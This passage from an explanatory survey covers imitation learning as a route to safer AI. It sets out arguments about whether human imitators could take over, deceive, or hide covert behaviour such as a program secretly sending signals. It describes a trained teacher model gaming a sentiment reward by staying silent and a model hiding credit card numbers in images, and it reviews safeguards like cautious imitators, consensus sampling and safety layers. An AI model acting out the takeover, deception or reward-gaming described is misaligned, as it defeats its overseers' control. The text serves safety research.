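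*Just Imitate Humans?* proposed using many fast imitations of people to prevent others from building dangerous AI. Groups of people would live in a house with a computer and respond to what it showed them, and a model would learn to imitate them. Another participant in the discussion worried that people, and therefore copies of them, might not be safe in extreme situations. Copies that managed other copies might realise what they were and panic, or develop ambitions. Cohen thought these risks were minor compared with those of other advanced AI, and that a copy would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion if the tasks were ones people can do and everyone was fairly content.

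Yudkowsky is less optimistic. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* he accepts that an exact imitation of a person would have that person's intentions, but asks how quickly this protection disappears as the copy becomes less exact. A copy whose only difference is that it is slightly less clever should be about as trustworthy as the original, but one that merely passes for human in conversation might not be. If asked for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it might write one that works but also secretly sends mobile phone signals. The cloning loss cannot distinguish between these two kinds of inexactness, just as it cannot distinguish gentler braking from steering into oncoming traffic.

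Yudkowsky also argued that many well-meaning copies don't necessarily make a well-meaning organisation. If each works for a day on a small piece of a problem, it may be that none of them understands what the whole system is doing. Christiano agreed that this could happen and that perfect imitation isn't plausible. He hoped to avoid the problem by combining weak agents without creating the pressures that make a system pursue the wrong goal.

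### One action or many

An imitator's scattered errors are very unlikely to add up to a takeover. If a takeover required 50 particular actions that no human would take, and the imitator had an independent one in 10,000 chance of taking each, the chance of it taking all 50 would be one in $10^{200}$. Errors can compound, as when a car leaves the road and keeps going, but compounding doesn't organize them into a plan.

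However, the 50 actions would not be independent if they had a common cause, such as a goal the model had learned. Krueger's argument and the one about deceptive alignment both involve such a cause, so the rarity of errors doesn't rebut either of them.

The argument also does not rule out disasters that take only one action. Suppose a model approves drug doses, and each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of being a fatal mistake. In a million decisions, it would make about 100 such mistakes. Hospitals can guard against human errors by having a second person check the dose, but a second copy of the same model is a weaker check because copies tend to share their failures. This is a strong objection to treating Cohen and Hutter's argument as a reason to trust imitators with dangerous equipment, though not to what they say about extinction, since few single actions could threaten humanity as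 a whole.

### The people being copied

A model that imitates a person perfectly is only as safe as that person. In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Geoffrey Miller objected that some groups, such as violent religious extremists, want mass death. Vasco Grilo replied that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, since Google's Gemini had cost about $630 million. Grilo also doubted that most people who argue for a smaller population would be willing to kill anyone.

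That reply concerns who trains a model, not who wrote its data. Suppose one writer in 10,000 is dangerously cruel, and a model imitates a randomly chosen writer in each conversation. In a million conversations, about 100 would involve a cruel character. Having the model choose the most common behaviour would remove most of them, but a user could still ask for such a character, and the insecure-code experiments suggest that narrow training can also bring one out.

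Developers can choose their demonstrators carefully, as Cohen proposed. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Cole Wyeth wants to build faithful digital copies of individual people and accepts that some might be dangerous. Wyeth would copy more than ten people so that the other copies could work together to restrain any dangerous ones.

Matthew Barnett made a different objection in the forum discussion. He argued that humans may have wanted to take over the world and never done so only because they couldn't. He said there are "zero data" on what a person would do with total power, so we cannot infer that a copy would refuse it. He agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because imitators are unlikely to become that powerful.

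Grilo answered that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth once they are comfortable, and that people usually gain power gradually. Grilo also argued that very few would want everyone dead, if only because nobody would be left to admire them. Barnett agreed, less confidently, that few people would want extinction, but thought at least 10% would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent if they could.

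Barnett's objection weakens the claim about power more than the claim about extinction. Cohen and Hutter's second premise, that very few people would accept human extinction, doesn't depend on whether anyone has had the chance to cause it. But that premise doesn't rule out tyranny, since a tyrant can keep everyone alive. An imitator with total power would also be far outside its training data, so we wouldn't know what the person would have done or whether the imitator would do the same.

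### Whether pure imitation can keep learning

If imitators are safe mainly because they are weak, it matters whether imitation alone can produce a highly capable system. Wyeth thinks it can, but suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default. Wyeth proposes training a new model from scratch to predict one person's actions, with recordings of the person's brain activity as an aid. The recordings would become increasingly out of date as training went on, so the model would have to predict the person's choice instead of detecting one already made. The finished copy could run faster as computers improved, and help with research on safer AI. Wyeth expects this approach to be less efficient than the usual methods, and says it would require a good theory of how such a copy keeps learning over a long time.

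Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that pure imitation cannot reproduce continual learning. In his example, a program learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its parameters over a million steps. Researchers train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process, and then freeze the transformer. To continue the imitation, the transformer would have to reproduce, with fixed parameters, the effect of millions of changes to the program's parameters. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. For the same reason, a language model cannot imitate someone who spends years developing a completely new field, though it can imitate someone who has spent a month on introductory category theory.

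Some readers replied that a model could write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because a person who has never studied linear algebra can't use a textbook on it, or notes from their future self, without first spending weeks learning the subject. Other readers thought that further training could teach a model to write explanations it would understand.

Wyeth agrees that current methods fall short, but sees no reason in principle why imitation training couldn't produce a model that learns as a person does, including by changing its own parameters. Byrnes objects that if developers instead add a separate learning process with its own objective, the safety argument no longer applies. For example, a Pac-Man program that began by imitating players who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if it then learned to maximize its score.

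The abilities of today's products don't settle the dispute, because those products have also been trained with reinforcement learning. Byrnes has suggested a cleaner test. Researchers would train a model on the record of AlphaZero improving from a beginner to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then see whether the model could keep improving to 3500 without further training. Byrnes and Wyeth both expect an ordinary transformer to fail. Wyeth expects future imitators to succeed if they can play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did, but Byrnes does not.

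## Imitators designed to keep rare events rare

An ordinary clone always acts, even where its training data are a poor guide to what a person would do. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help in such situations. They also proved a limit on how likely it is to cause events that the demonstrator would rarely cause. They had in mind work where nobody can start over after a mistake, such as sales, where an offended client may never come back. The imitator therefore learns while it works, with no separate training period, and asks for help less often as it learns.

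### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight that reflects how plausible it is. It then repeats these steps:

1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
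3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. Choose an action with these probabilities. If the kept models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance of asking the demonstrator to act instead.

If $K$ is the set of kept models, the imitator's own probability for action $a$ and its probability of asking are

$$m(a)=\min_{\pi\in K}\pi(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a m(a)$$

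Suppose two kept models describe a driver approaching a yellow light. One gives braking a probability of 90% and accelerating 10%, while the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then has a 60% chance of braking, a 10% chance of accelerating, and a 30% chance of asking.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would, so it never chooses one that the demonstrator never takes. Behavioural cloning tends to do the opposite, because its loss encourages hedging. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces that chance but keeps more models, so the imitator asks more often.

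Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation involves four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each choice, a client wants "yes" with a fixed probability of one third, two thirds or 1, which makes 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more probable under some other set of tastes than under their own. A single "no" on a choice where they always want "yes" is enough to make them quit.

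With $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. That is 1.5% of all steps, but about 4% of the steps with a client to serve, since most steps had none. The demonstrator was a program, the true model was on the list by design, and the example did not include an ordinary clone for comparison.

### How strong the guarantee is

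The main result, the Preserving Unlikeliness theorem, covers any bad event $B$ in the first $t$ steps. If $B$ would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator. Let $p$ be its probability under the demonstrator, $|A|$ the number of possible actions, and $E$ the event that the true model never drops out. Then

$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B\cap E)\le\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

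$$s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The theorem assumes that the true model is on the imitator's list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. It also assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator responds differently depending on who chose an action. Developers have to estimate $w$ to set $\alpha$ well, and there is no general method for doing so.

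With 1,000 steps, two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, $s$ is 504 million and $t^2s$ is $5.04\times10^{14}$. The bound is below 1 only if the large bracket exceeds the cube root of $t^2s$, about 79,600, which requires $p$ to be below about $10^{-34{,}562}$. The chance of a fair coin landing heads 1,000 times in a row is about $10^{-301}$. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound on the chance of an accident that a person would cause once in a million runs.

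The true model could also drop out, with probability up to 10%, and the bound doesn't cover runs where that happens. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0001 would cut this probability to at most 0.1%, but $p$ would then have to be below about $10^{-3{,}456{,}000}$.

Much of this weakness comes from the proof rather than the imitator. The proof uses a limit on how often the imitator asks, which is that the cubes of its probabilities of asking add up to at most $s$ on average. Here $s$ is 504 million, but over 1,000 steps the cubes cannot add up to more than 1,000, because each probability is at most 1.

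Asking the demonstrator for help can make rare mistakes more likely. Suppose the kept models agree that the demonstrator makes a fatal slip once in 1,000 decisions but disagree completely about whether the demonstrator otherwise goes left or right. The imitator then makes the slip itself once in 1,000 decisions and asks the demonstrator on nearly all the others. The demonstrator also slips once in 1,000 times when asked, so the total rate nearly doubles. In general, a step with a probability $\theta$ of asking can multiply an action's probability by at most $1+\theta$. If the probabilities of asking never add up to more than 5 in a run, no event can become more than $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as under the demonstrator, provided that the true model stays on the list. A usable safety rate would require a reliable limit on this total probability of asking.

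### Adding rewards to an imitator

The usual KL penalty does not stop reinforcement learning from making an imitator's rare behaviour common. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the imitator's probability of giving answer $y$, $R(y)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An answer that the imitator never gives still has zero probability after training. But suppose the imitator gives a strange answer once in 22,000 times, though the person it imitates might never give it, and the reward for that answer is $10\beta$ higher than for any other. Training multiplies the odds of the strange answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the final model gives it about half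 the time.

Cohen and colleagues showed this with Mixtral, in a conversation between a teacher and a student. The student was the base model, and the teacher was a policy built on the same model and trained by reinforcement learning. Another program scored each of the student's replies for sentiment from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation.

The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the teacher always does something that the imitator does with probability $p$, it uses $\ln(1/p)$ nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the teacher always show behaviour that the imitator would show in one conversation in 22,000, and 20 nats lets it show behaviour that would appear in one in 485 million.

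With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence from Mixtral, but after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more scored replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it used most of the allowed divergence on the same strategy, with moderate success.

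GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original model's over the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time. Longer conversations with the same budget had a lower divergence per token, but silence was about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20. Developers who look only at the divergence per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

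The experiment has no measured human baseline. Cohen and colleagues argue that a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" would appear in fewer than one real conversation in 22,000. If so, the trained teacher's behaviour was further from a human's than from the imitator's. The sample was also small, with six trained teachers left after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little.

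They propose measuring the divergence from the cautious imitator instead. Its own probability for each action is never higher than the person's, provided that the true model is among those it keeps, so for any trained policy $\pi$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,m)\ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,h)$$

where $h$ is the person's policy. A model that stays within a budget relative to the cautious imitator is then within the same budget relative to the person. Sometimes no action will fit the budget, and the model has to ask for help. The limit could also hold back superhuman performance. Nobody has tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a large model. An ensemble of several networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every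 important possibility.

### Asking when an ensemble disagrees

Some robots already use ensembles of networks to decide when to ask a human for help. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a version of DAgger in which the robot asks if its networks disagree about what to do or if it estimates a low chance of completing the task. Developers set the thresholds for both signals, which determine how much work the human has to do, but the method depends on how accurate those signals are.

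Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, compared several such methods in a driving simulator. Each method required the expert's attention for about 2,000 steps. The success rates are for the car driving alone after training, so they measure how much it learned from the expert, not how safe it was while it could still request help.

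| Method | When the expert takes over | Total steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Drives throughout | 2,000 | 33% |
| HG-DAgger | When the expert sees a need | 2,000 | 61% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | When the networks disagree | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | When the networks disagree or the risk seems high | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM (the paper's method) | When a learned rule predicts a need | 7,700 | 82% |
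| The expert | – | – | 84% |

AIM trains a network to give high scores to actions that differ from the expert's, and the car requests the expert's help when its next action scores in roughly the top 5%. Another method requests help when an ensemble of networks disagrees by more than a threshold. In one test, the car in front swerved right and the expert would have intervened, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold. This can happen because networks trained on the same data can all be confident and wrong. The ensemble did trigger a request on a curve that the car could already handle.

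The expert was a trained program, because experiments with people are slow and their results vary. A program can take over at any step without warning, but a person who may have to take over within a second must keep watching the road, even if the car rarely requests help. The number of requests therefore understates the human time involved.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent whose every decision carries some risk of irreparable harm. They prove that, in the worst case, the agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one.

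Both the extra risk over a whole run and the rate of asking for help can shrink towards zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn. The proof also requires that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same idea, and its agent acts alone in situations close to ones it has asked about and asks for help in others. The assumption about similar situations is doubtful for tasks like flying a drone around a restricted area, where similar situations can need different routes.

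### Answering only when models agree

If no expert is available, a system can refuse to answer unless several models would have given the same answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method for $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, though nobody needs to know which. The system picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and accepts that answer with probability

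$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities the models give the answer}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If the algorithm rejects an answer, it tries again, and after $R$ failed attempts it refuses. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. For example, if two of three models each have a one-in-a-million risk, the risk over ten attempts is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does. This guarantee is much more usable than the Preserving Unlikeliness theorem, but it applies to one request at a time and assumes that some of the models are already safe.

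The drawback of consensus sampling is that it refuses some requests. If the answers of the two safe models overlap by 20%, the system may refuse up to 35% of requests even after ten attempts. In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned one of those pictures, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. Long answers are much harder to handle, because ordinary language models may overlap very little on them. Agreement also doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models share.

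### Safety layers

A safety layer lets the imitator propose an action but changes it if it could lead to a collision. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built one for imitators of human drivers recorded by drones above a highway. It calculates the worst danger that could follow from each action:

$$w(s,a)=\min_{\pi}\max_{\sigma}\max_{t'} d(s_{t'})$$

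where $\pi$ is the car's own later driving, $\sigma$ is what the other vehicles do, and $d$ is positive if there is a collision at time $t'$. An action is safe if $w$ is zero or less, which means that some later manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, avoids a collision whatever the others do. If the proposed action is unsafe, the layer moves it to the nearest range of safe ones.

Imitators trained with GAIL, which rewards them for driving like the human drivers, crashed or left the road in 11% to 13% of runs. With the safety layer, they did so in 0%. Penalising collisions during training, instead of adding the layer, gave a rate of 11% to 22%. With the layer, the imitators' paths over four seconds were on average 26% to 32% further from the human driver's than without it.

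Adding a safety layer only after training can push a car into situations it hasn't learned to handle. Geiger and Straehle prove that the imitation error can then grow with the square of the run's length, whereas it grows only in proportion to the length if the car is trained with the layer. In the highway test, though, the two approaches imitated almost equally well.

The zero-crash result covers less than an accident record would. The researchers removed starting positions that were already unsafe, ignored vehicles behind the car, and replayed the other drivers' recorded movements. The guarantee also assumes limits on how fast other vehicles can move and accelerate. Planning for the worst case can make a car overly cautious, and Geiger and Straehle note that people often strike a better balance.

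How a safety layer intervenes matters a great deal for robot arms. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) trained policies on human teleoperation and added a filter that slows or stops the arm without changing its path. They compared this filter with a common alternative that steers the arm away from danger. The table gives success rates.

| Test | No filter | Braking along the path | Steering away |
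|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, three tasks | 91% | 69–72% | 4% |
| Real robot, sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 43% |
| Real robot, average of four tests | 79% | 80% | not tested |

On the real robot, the unfiltered policies broke the safety limits 56% of the time and at least once in every run, while the braking filter prevented every violation. A violation doesn't mean anyone got hurt, because the limits are strict, and in the sorting task the arm must stop completely whenever a collision is possible. In simulation, most of the lost performance came from translating the policy's commands into joint movements, since success was only 70% even when the filter never braked. Steering away did badly because it often moved the arm to positions the demonstrations didn't cover.

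A collision filter doesn't prevent a robot from putting an object in the wrong place. Two other systems try to keep the robot succeeding at its task. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) uses training data to learn the states from which a policy is likely to succeed, and guides the robot back to them if it strays. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) uses a similar recovery controller and aims to guarantee that the policy achieves its maximum possible success rate. Even with that guarantee, a robot whose maximum is 90% would still fail one time in ten.
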